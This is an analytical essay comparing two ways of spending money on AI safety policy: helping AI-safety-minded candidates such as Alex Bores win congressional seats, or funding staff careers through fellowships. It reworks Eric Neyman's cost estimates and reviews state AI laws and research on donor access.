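A member who understands AI can also advise those who don't. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and former computer scientist and game developer, told NOTUS that members "rely on silos of expertise" in technology policy. Kevin Hern, his predecessor as House Republicans' policy chair, said Congress has "quite a deficiency" in AI knowledge. Obernolte leads House Republicans' work on AI and became policy chair in his third term, which suggests that technical knowledge can help a member rise fairly quickly.

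Passing new rules will be much harder than stopping bad ones. NDTV Profit points out that a federal law has to get through both chambers and avoid a veto, which gives a determined opponent several chances to stop or dilute it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, more than the new Democratic majority has, and President Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Until then, a sympathetic member may achieve more by helping Democrats block a weak federal law that overrides the states than by sponsoring a strong one.

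### Testing Neyman's guesses

Neyman suggested that a champion could secure a $1 billion line in the federal budget, and expected Bores's election to increase funding for research on catastrophic AI risks by about $50 million a year on average. If all the extra money came from $1 billion lines, that average would imply a 5 percent chance of Bores securing one each year.

That seems too high for a first term. A billion dollars is comparable to the annual budget of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Members who don't sit on the Appropriations Committee can ask it to fund a programme, but so can every other member. A sympathetic member might more realistically get $10 million for safety testing, and would need to do that five times a year to match Neyman's average.

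His guesses about later office, 4 percent each for the Senate and a cabinet-level post, are more reasonable. He also gave Bores, if elected, a 2 percent chance of becoming governor and a 0.2 percent chance of becoming president. About half of all senators previously served in the House. If five representatives move to the Senate in each two-year Congress while 70 new ones arrive, roughly 7 percent of new representatives eventually become senators. The odds vary by state. Colorado has four House members for each senator, New York has 13 and California has 26, so Rutinel in Colorado probably has a better chance than Wiener in California. The cabinet figure looks a little high for an ordinary member, since it would put about 17 of the 435 current representatives in a future cabinet. But a president who wanted a commerce secretary who knew about AI would have fewer people to choose from, which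 would improve the odds for a member with that expertise.

Neyman also estimated how much Bores's election would reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe:

| Step | Neyman's guess |
|---|---|
| Difference in existential risk between generally wise and generally unwise US decisions on AI | 5 percentage points |
| Congress's share of the importance of those decisions | 10 percent |
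| Improvement in Congress's decisions with Bores as a member | 2 percent |
| Allowance for influence outside Congress, such as a cabinet post | × 2 |
| Reduction in existential risk | 1 in 5,000 |

Readers who think AI is unlikely to cause such a catastrophe will reject the first number. The third is questionable even for readers who accept the first. Congress has 535 voting members, so an equal share of influence would be about 0.19 percent. Neyman's 2 percent for Bores is more than ten times that. An expert could have this much influence over an obscure clause, but probably not over a dispute in which party leaders and donors have already taken sides. If Bores had only three times an equal share, the reduction in risk would be about 1 in 18,000.

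### What champions achieved in the states

Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. California's legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener followed it with SB 53, a milder bill that relied mostly on disclosure, and Newsom signed it in 2025. The American Prospect reports that OpenAI and other large technology firms helped to weaken SB 53 too.

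Both bills had effects outside California. Neyman says the veto of SB 1047 led Bores to make AI safety his first priority. In July 2026, Illinois adopted a law like SB 53 but added a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course*. A champion can therefore influence policy through a failed bill, if other politicians take up the idea.

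But SB 53 also gave opponents of stronger rules a ready-made alternative. New York's legislature passed Bores's RAISE Act in June 2025, 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. These majorities were large enough to override a veto. But New York governors can also negotiate "chapter amendments", changes to a bill that has already passed, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

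Bores and his co-sponsor, state senator Andrew Gounardes, won back some of what Hochul had removed. The table is based mainly on City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

| | Legislature's bill | Hochul's proposal | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What companies must report | Incidents, including threats they believe are imminent | Only confirmed incidents | Incidents they know of or reasonably believe have happened |
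| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Companies may not release them | No ban | No ban, but safety plans must include a warning |
| Which companies the law covers | Those that spend enough on computing | Those with enough revenue | Those with more than $500 million in revenue |

The revenue test leaves out companies that have raised billions from investors but sell little. According to Longterm Wiki, the maximum fines also fell, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the talks. Leading the Future supported the final act despite its campaign against Bores, according to an article reposted by the Office of Ted Lieu.

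Without the sponsors' persistence, New York would have had a copy of California's law, with a reporting deadline five times as long as the one it got. But the sponsors couldn't save the ban on releasing dangerous models, the provision most directly aimed at preventing a catastrophe. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether its remaining provisions make AI any safer.

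Rutinel's law fared worse. He and Representative Brianna Titone were co-prime sponsors of Colorado's SB 24-205 and presented it to a House committee (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). His campaign called it "the most far-reaching AI legislation in the country". The law dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and did little about catastrophic risk.

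Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop it, and in April 2026 the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. LawFuel describes this as the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law. The legislature passed a narrower bill by large majorities, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lists Rutinel as one of many co-sponsors, but no longer as a main sponsor.

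The new law no longer requires companies to take reasonable care against discrimination, run risk-management programmes or complete annual impact assessments, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). From January 2027, companies must tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them. Anyone who gets a bad result can ask for an explanation, correct false personal data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person review the decision. Colorado adopted detailed rules in November, but a court order prevents the state's attorney general from enforcing the law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's expected motion. If xAI doesn't file the motion, that obstacle may disappear. The case could delay or stop enforcement, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

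These records probably overstate what the same politicians could do in Washington. Wiener, Bores and Rutinel all had a legislative majority and a governor from their own party, and they still lost major provisions. Wiener was one of 40 state senators and will be one of 435 representatives, with a president from the other party. However, all three learned how to preserve part of a bill under heavy lobbying, and few new members of Congress have done this on AI.

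### The candidate who would have won instead

A donor who helps a champion win gains only the difference between the champion and whoever would otherwise have taken the seat. If Micah Lasher, who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, does half as much for AI safety as Bores would have, electing Bores would have reduced existential risk by 1 in 10,000, half of Neyman's estimate.

Wiener's case may be similar. One of his rivals, Saikat Chakrabarti, publicly asked why Anthropic had released a new model despite its concern about safety. Transformer reported that Dean Ball, the former White House AI adviser, saw this as an attempt to run to Wiener's left on the issue. If Chakrabarti was the likely alternative, the two might have voted the same way, so Wiener's main advantage is his experience of passing AI laws. Rutinel defeated a Republican incumbent, so his victory probably changed more votes in Congress.

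Donors could also hope to change a seat's policy without changing who holds it, by making a candidate fear the voters. *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) used House votes from 1946 to 1995 to test whether general elections have this effect. It compared districts that a Democrat had barely won with districts that a Republican had barely won. These districts are otherwise very similar, so luck largely decides which party holds the seat and has an incumbent's advantage at the next election. If candidates adapt to voters, a party with this advantage can be more partisan, while its weaker opponent has to move towards the centre.

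Suppose holding the seat makes Democrats 50 percentage points more likely to win the next election, and Democrats score 40 points higher than Republicans on a scale of liberal voting. The greater chance of a Democratic winner should then raise the seat's average score by 20 points. If the average rises by 30, the extra ten points must come from candidates changing their positions. Lee and colleagues found no such extra effect. Voters chose between two candidates' policies without changing either candidate's position. *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"* (Button 2018) extended the data to 2012, used newer methods, and got the same result.

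This supports backing candidates who already hold the right views, as does Leading the Future's experience in 2026. Byron Donalds, whom it supported for governor of Florida, endorsed state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal "guardrails".

The finding applies less to a contest like Bores's, because Lee and colleagues studied general elections between the parties and suggested that primaries may influence policy more. They also measured members' overall voting records, which could stay the same even if a member changed position on one new issue. A representative who has never thought about AI may be easier to influence on AI than on taxes or abortion. The study therefore does not rule out Neyman's worry that super PACs frighten members away from AI safety.

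### Persuading members who already have seats

Congress may already contain more potential allies than Neyman assumed. *What Washington Says About AGI* surveyed members' public statements before the 2026 elections, using one AI model to find each member's statements and another to score them. About 20 members appeared to take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Roughly two thirds of them also showed some concern about safety, while the rest cared mainly about competition with China.

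Three of the most concerned members have technical backgrounds. Bill Foster used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was taking a master's course in machine learning. The author checked some of the results but describes the scores as noisy. A commenter who works in policy warned that a member can express concern about a problem and still vote against every bill that addresses it. The list is a reasonable guide to whom to approach, but it does not show who would spend political effort on the subject.

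Some sitting members already do this. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill that would let the federal government intervene in the release of AI models and would require companies to disclose more about safety. Some AI-safety advocates and industry insiders supported an early draft, but other Democrats objected because it could have limited state AI laws. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

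Persuading a senior member can be worth more than electing a new one. Committee chairs get their bills much further than first-term members do, so a chair who adopts AI safety as one of several priorities might achieve more than a newcomer devoted to it. A new Democratic chair in January 2027 will have this power immediately. New members also need time to learn procedure, although experienced staff can help.

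The survey found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members. Many of them may not have a firm position yet, so they are better prospects than members who have publicly sided with the industry. A safety group could offer them briefings, technical advice on a bill or evidence of what their constituents think. But a member who agrees after a briefing may lose interest when another issue becomes urgent, or back down when a super PAC threatens to spend against them. Bores had already faced that kind of pressure and kept working on the RAISE Act.

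In October 2025, Neyman considered Bores's campaign two to three times better than any alternative political use of money, and ranked building relationships with sitting members second. Bores has since lost, and Democrats have won the House. A donor choosing now would have to compare the next promising candidate with the chairs and undecided members of the new Congress. After a year, the donor could check which of those members had sponsored a bill, offered an amendment or voted against a weak bill.

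## What a seat costs and what a staff career costs

Eric Neyman appears to be the only writer who has estimated the cost of both routes. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, he compared the cost of helping Bores win a House seat with the cost of starting someone on a career in AI governance. The comparison is one short passage, and he called the career figure an "admittedly wild guess". But his numbers are explicit enough to rework, and he has since changed some of them.

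### One seat or about ten careers

Neyman estimated that $85,000 donated on the day Bores launched his campaign would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. A hundred such points would cost $8.5 million. He guessed that spending on training could create one extra career focused on catastrophic AI risks for every $500,000 to $1 million, so $8.5 million would pay for between 8 and 17 careers. Neyman put the number at about ten, and thought ten such careers were probably worth substantially less than having Bores in Congress, though perhaps by less than a factor of ten.

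The $8.5 million is the marginal cost of raising Bores's chances by one percentage point, $85,000, multiplied by 100 so that it can be compared with the cost of a whole staff career. A donor with $85,000 was choosing between adding that one point and covering roughly a tenth of the cost of a career.

Let r be the value of one career as a share of the value of having Bores in Congress. The two uses of money are equally good when

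r = cost of one career ÷ cost of one seat

If a staff career costs $500,000, the break-even r is about 6 percent, and at $1 million it is about 12 percent. Neyman guessed that a typical technical AI-safety researcher who went into government would be worth 1 to 3 percent as much as Bores in Congress. On those numbers, the donation to Bores was between two and twelve times as good as spending the same money on staff careers.

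Neyman's guess of 1 to 3 percent comes from a different part of his argument, about who should avoid donating. It may not fit the people a fellowship trains, because a researcher who takes a government job late and reluctantly could achieve less than someone who chose policy work and prepared for it. His remark about ten careers allows a wider range. If ten careers are worth between a tenth of a seat and slightly less than a whole seat, r is between 1 and 10 percent, and the top of that range overlaps with the break-even values.

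Horizon's pay is a rough check on Neyman's price for a career. A fellow in the 2027 class costs $147,000 in salary and benefits for one year. Neyman assumed that a "low two-digit percentage" of fellows would end up in AI governance because of their fellowship. At 15 percent, creating one career takes nearly seven fellows and about $980,000. At 30 percent, it costs $490,000. His range is therefore reasonable for one-year fellowships, although second terms, training and Horizon's own staff would add to the cost. But his price leaves out the value of the fellowship year itself. The seven fellows in the 15 percent case would also do seven years of work for their hosts, even if six of them would have found a policy career anyway.

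Neyman also said he did not know of any great way to fund such careers. He used them as a benchmark for the Bores donation and was not recommending against them.

### The price six months later

By April 2026 the price had risen sharply. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* estimated that $3,500 had an effect of just over 0.01 percentage points, which works out to roughly $350,000 per point and $35 million for the notional seat.

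The break-even r then falls to between 1.4 and 2.9 percent, within Neyman's guess of 1 to 3 percent. A donor who accepted all his numbers would have had little reason to prefer either route. Neyman did not draw this conclusion himself, but it follows from simple arithmetic on his figures.

By April, Neyman thought a Bores win would be worth more than he had first supposed, because the industry's attacks had made Bores so prominent. He did not say how much more. If it was worth one and a half times as much, a career worth 1 to 3 percent of the old value would be worth only 0.7 to 2 percent of the new one, and Bores would be slightly ahead again. But Neyman still considered the campaign substantially better than any other donation then available for making AI go well, so he must have valued a career at the low end of his range or doubted that a donor could create one for $1 million.

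According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, Bores's odds on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent in November 2025 to 31 percent the day before the primary. Super PACs that favour AI-safety rules spent more than $19 million supporting him. If their money had caused the whole rise, each percentage point would have cost about $900,000 on average. But press coverage probably caused some of the rise, spending for his opponent worked against it, and much of the supporting money arrived near the end. The average is useful mainly as a warning that the price per point for the first $85,000 is a poor guide to the price per point for the last $85,000.

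### How the answer changes with the assumptions

The value of a full-length staff career relative to that of replacing an indifferent member with Bores is r. The next table shows how large r must be for the staff route to match the campaign under different assumptions. These figures are calculated from inputs that are mostly guesses.

| Assumption | Break-even r, October 2025 | Break-even r, April 2026 |
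|---|---|---|
| Neyman's cost of $500,000 to $1 million a career | 6–12% | 1.4–2.9% |
| Fellowship creates careers for 60% of fellows ($245,000 each) | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Fellowship creates careers for 10% of fellows ($1.47 million each) | 17% | 4.2% |
| Careers last half as long | 12–24% | 2.9–5.7% |
| The likely alternative winner would do half as much as Bores | 3–6% | 0.7–1.4% |
| Half of the seat's value comes too late to matter | 3–6% | 0.7–1.4% |

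The rows for 60 and 10 percent correspond to the two cases considered earlier, in which 90 of 100 alumni stay in policy but either 30 or 80 would have done so anyway. A programme with 90 percent retention could be three times better than Neyman assumed or somewhat worse. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

Career length matters because a House member can hold a safe seat for decades, while many aides leave Congress within a few years. Suppose an aide has 5 percent as much influence on AI policy each year as a member who champions AI safety, and the member serves for 20 years. An aide who stays for ten years then has 2.5 percent of the member's total influence, while one who leaves after three has only 0.75 percent. Someone who rises to run a committee's staff would have more influence than either aide, since influence grows with seniority.

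The value of electing Bores in Manhattan depended heavily on who would win otherwise. Micah Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so a fair starting guess is that having him in the seat is worth half as much as having Bores. But Lasher's main promises on AI concerned data centres, government surveillance and insurance for workers' wages, whereas Bores wanted independent safety tests for the most advanced models and contingency plans that might include a way to shut AI systems down. A donor who cares mostly about catastrophic risk could reasonably put Lasher below half. In a district where the other candidate opposes all regulation, the seat might be worth more than the first row of the table assumes, because the donation would also remove a vote against regulation.

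The last row concerns time. Neyman expected about half of Bores's influence to come from outside Congress, for instance through a later cabinet post. If the important decisions about AI come before 2030, that half is mostly worthless. Early decisions would also make the staff route less valuable, perhaps by more, because much of a staff career's value comes in its second decade.

Aides already in Congress could also work on the AI bill drafted in 2026, while anyone elected that November had to wait until January 2027. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented the draft of nearly 300 pages, called the Great American AI Act, in June. According to Leicht's *The Flood*, the bill would turn the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law and fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in return for overriding many state laws. Prominent AI-safety groups rejected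 it.

For a donor deciding in December 2026, the next regular House elections are almost two years away, and the winners take office in January 2029. New money for a fellowship might put an extra person in an office by the summer of 2028, only a few months sooner, and that person would be a beginner. Someone who thinks the crucial decisions will come in 2027 should probably fund neither candidates nor fellowships and look for ways to help members and aides who are already there.

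The price of a vote matters more than any of these changes. The even-odds range from Dickens, $36,000 to $380,000 a point, implies that a seat costs between $3.6 million and $38 million, so the break-even r could be anywhere from 1.3 to 28 percent. Dickens also pointed out that the model stops at the election. Donors ultimately want to know how much a dollar reduces the danger from AI, which is much harder to estimate. There is the same difficulty with r, because it compares two effects on policy that nobody has measured.

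### What other donors and researchers think

Other published judgements are less explicit, and several disagree with Neyman about what to compare.

In December 2025, Neyman rated donations to Bores about 25 times better than donations to standard AI-safety charities such as the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker. For donors who care only about preventing AI from taking control, he lowered this to about ten times. If ten staff careers that cost about as much as a seat were worth more than a tenth of that seat, his first estimate would make training staff more than 2.5 times as good as donating to those charities. He has also listed staffing governments with competent people and electing good candidates as two ways to make sure that sensible people make the most important decisions about AI.

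Neyman's second choice among candidates was Scott Wiener. On the day Wiener announced his campaign, Neyman thought a donation to him was about 75 percent as good as one to Bores had been two days earlier, mainly because Nancy Pelosi had not yet said whether she would give up the seat. She retired, and Wiener won it. Bores lost, so donors who followed only Neyman's first recommendation did not help anyone get into Congress, while those who followed both helped Wiener.

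*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* asked instead what better policy is worth. Its 50 respondents, readers of a blog who had experience in AI alignment, compared the value of various goods with that of training one more technical alignment researcher. They typically valued training a researcher as much as giving a good grant-maker $125,000. They valued an improvement in US AI policy from the 50th to the 55th percentile of possible outcomes at about $8.1 million.

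That is close to the price of Neyman's notional seat, so Bores would have to improve American AI policy by about five points to be worth the money. Neyman's own guesses about Bores's influence, in Congress and beyond, multiply out to an improvement of only 0.4 percent. If one percent on Neyman's scale is roughly one point on the survey's, the survey counts against both routes. Its respondents would value the seat at about $650,000, a thirteenth of what it cost at the cheapest moment, and a career worth 2 percent of the seat at only $13,000.

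The survey result is also fragile, because the five-point question is abstract and the respondents came from a community that does a lot of technical research and may overvalue it. One commenter called the results "extremely implausibly bearish on public policy", given that the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Others replied that some think tanks seem influential on budgets of a few million dollars, so $8 million for a five-point improvement would be about right.

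In the same discussion, someone familiar with MATS, a programme that trains AI-safety researchers, said that adding one person to a class cost only a fifth or a quarter of the roughly $100,000 at which the survey valued a graduate. A sceptic answered that the extra person is usually weaker than the typical participant, and that other organisations had already paid for much of their preparation. The second objection also applies to Horizon's fellowships, because applicants have learned their field elsewhere. The $147,000 therefore covers moving an AI specialist into government, but not all of the training that came before.

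The commenter who gave the MATS figure would also have traded more than ten of the survey's government researchers for one person with enough experience to know how government works. If that is right, averages leave out most of what matters, and a programme that keeps a few people in Congress for ten years may do more than one that places many for a year.

Some donors reject the staff route. *Where I am donating in 2024* rules out donating to Horizon and prefers groups such as PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. *Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that research charities have plenty of money while groups that lobby for AI-safety laws do not. Lobbying is a third option that Neyman's comparison of seats and careers leaves out.

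### Donors who may want a government job

Backing a candidate can also reduce a person's chances of getting a staff job. Federal campaign donations are public, so a researcher who gives to Bores today may find it harder to get a job in a Republican administration later. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, whose author consulted roughly seven people in policy, tries to estimate how much harder.

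The law forbids agencies to choose career civil servants by party, but the guide estimates that having given more than $10,000 to Democrats makes it about 20 percent harder to join the civil service under the Trump administration. It considers this about as big a handicap as lacking a security clearance. Donations seem to matter little for engineers and other technical staff without leadership roles, but they matter far more for the roughly 4,000 political appointees, whom the White House screens for loyalty. The author heard a story about someone who lost a fairly important appointment over a $25 donation made to Hillary Clinton years earlier.

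Giving to both parties does not make a person look neutral. The guide suggests that a former Democratic donor would need to show a convincing change of heart and give Republicans about five times as much. These are second-hand reports and personal estimates, and the people the author consulted disagreed about how cautious to be. Under Neyman's original post, one reader insisted that nobody looks up such records, and another replied that they had done so, though not when hiring.

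Neyman turned the trade-off into a rule. Let p be the chance that a donor will later want a government job, and let r be the value of having that donor in government as a share of having Bores in Congress. The rule takes four steps:

| Step | Technical researcher | Governance researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of giving $7,000 to Bores, and to similar candidates later | 0.2% of a seat | 0.2% of a seat |
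| Chance that an administration screens for donations | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the donation then costs the donor the job | 20% | 40% |
| Donate if p × r is below | 2% | 1% |

The $7,000 donation bought about 0.07 percentage points for Bores. Neyman roughly tripled this to 0.2 percentage points because someone willing to donate to Bores would presumably also give to the next equally good candidate. The expected loss for a technical researcher is 50 percent × 20 percent × p × r, or a tenth of p × r, which equals that benefit when p × r is 2 percent.

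Suppose a technical researcher has a 10 percent chance of wanting a government job and would be worth 3 percent as much as Bores in that job. Multiplying the two gives 0.3 percent, far below the limit, so this researcher should donate. A governance researcher who would be worth the same in government but has a 50 percent chance of wanting the job gets 1.5 percent and should not donate.

The April figures make the rule much stricter. A $3,500 donation in April bought about 0.01 points, or 0.03 after the same tripling, which lowers the limits to about 0.3 percent for technical researchers and 0.15 percent for governance researchers. The technical researcher in the example had an easy decision in October but would have been exactly at the limit by April.

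Small donations have the worst tradeoff, because they do almost nothing for a candidate but may look as bad to an employer as large ones. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* warns that even a donation of about $3 can damage a career, often before the donor has thought of working in government. The career guide advises against giving less than $500 a year.

The guide also includes a quiz that is deliberately hard to pass. A security clearance earns four points, willingness to work for the Trump administration earns three, and having donated to Democrats loses points. The guide tells people not to donate to Democrats if they score at least 11, or if they are seriously considering a policy career and would work under Republicans. Its author expects that the government might one day need one to five very senior technical people who deeply understand AI's dangers. A few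 dozen well-suited people who avoid these donations would be more than enough, so other researchers could donate freely.

At present, nearly the reverse happens. According to the guide, most people in policy have donated to someone, while many technical researchers never have. The guide also notes that some experts disagreed with it, arguing that if the executive branch matters much more than Congress for AI, keeping specialists eligible for jobs there is worth more than any donation. Neyman accepts the premise, since he attributes only a tenth of the importance of US decisions on AI to Congress. But a few senior officials make many of those decisions, and few of the researchers who hold back their donations will ever work for one of them.

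### Whether donors get a hearing

A donation might also help the donor's cause by improving access to officials, whoever wins. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested this with a randomised experiment. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, sought support for a bill to ban a chemical by asking 191 House members of one party to meet about a dozen of its local members. None of the 191 had yet co-sponsored the bill.

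The researchers sorted congressional offices into groups of three with similar members, then chose one office in each group at random. The email to that office described the people who would attend the meeting as local campaign donors, while the emails to the other two described them as local constituents. All the attendees had donated to political campaigns. The request was otherwise the same, asking to meet the member of Congress or, if that wasn't possible, a senior aide.

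| Most senior person the group met | Told "constituents" | Told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Member or any senior aide | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" made little difference to whether the group got a meeting, but a large difference to whom it met. Chance would rarely produce gaps as big as those in the second and third rows. The gap for members themselves is less certain, and all these percentages come from small counts. Only eight of the 64 offices told about donors provided the member or chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127.

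The emails did not say that the visitors had given to the member they were asking to see. Kalla and Broockman suggest that politicians may court people who have given elsewhere, either to seek a donation or to stop them from funding an opponent. If so, Bores's donors may have gained something despite his defeat, because they can now truthfully tell their own representative's office that they are active donors.

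The experiment provides no evidence on whether access changes policy. Nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and the House never voted on it. The effect may also differ for members of the party the study left out, and for a subject like AI on which rich donors already compete for attention. The donors got half an hour, usually with an aide. A fellow in the same office can talk to the legislative director every day, so a staff post is a far better way to get an office's attention than a record of donations.

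### The case for paying for both

Once donors have given a candidate the legal maximum, they have to turn to super PACs and similar groups, which are less than a fifth as effective per dollar in most races, according to the career guide. The next table gives the value of each donation as a percentage of a seat, assuming that r is 2 percent, that a career costs $500,000 to $1 million, and that super PAC money is exactly a fifth as effective as a direct gift.

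| Donation | Given to Bores's campaign or allies | Given to train staff |
|---|---|---|
| $3,500 on launch day, October 2025 | 0.04% | 0.007–0.014% |
| $3,500 in April 2026 | 0.01% | 0.007–0.014% |
| $1 million in April 2026 | 0.6% | 2–4% |

A person of ordinary means could do much more for AI safety by giving to Bores early than by giving to a fellowship, but a millionaire who came to the race late should have funded the fellowship. Tax rules also favor the fellowship, because gifts to charities are usually deductible and campaign donations are not. The last row leaves out the effect on other politicians, which is the main reason large donors cite for funding super PACs. Neither route can absorb unlimited money at these prices. Votes became more expensive as the Manhattan race filled up, and Horizon lacks the staff to run a larger class.

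Each route also makes the other more valuable. New members benefit from experienced aides, and Wiener and Rutinel are about to hire theirs. Suppose a champion without an AI specialist has a 10 percent chance of getting a safety clause into law in one Congress, a specialist working for an indifferent member has a 2 percent chance, and a champion with a specialist has a 15 percent chance. The specialist then adds five percentage points in the champion's office but only two in the indifferent member's. In that case, r rises after a champion wins, and some of the money that went to campaigns in 2026 should go to staff in 2027.

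Donors cannot simply arrange this match, because Horizon's fellows choose which offices to approach. The member can avoid this restriction by hiring an ordinary aide on their own payroll, but has to find one who knows AI and accepts a congressional salary. Former fellows are the obvious candidates.

The two routes also fail for different reasons. Bores lost by a few thousand votes and his supporters' money was gone, while the fellows placed that year kept their jobs. A new president can dismiss every appointee who works on AI but can't remove a member of Congress. A donor who is unsure which risk is greater has a reason to fund both routes, even if one looks slightly better on average.

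The main argument against funding both is that campaign money can make it harder to place staff. Horizon needs offices of both parties to trust its fellows, and its critics already say its donors are buying influence. A super PAC that attacks a senator could make that senator's office suspicious of any fellow whose programme has the same funders. According to the career guide, a public connection with effective altruism or AI safety may now hurt an applicant for a federal job more than party affiliation does. Using separate organisations and donors would reduce this problem. The contribution limits already encourage some separation, because a campaign needs thousands of small donors, while a fellowship can manage with a few large ones.
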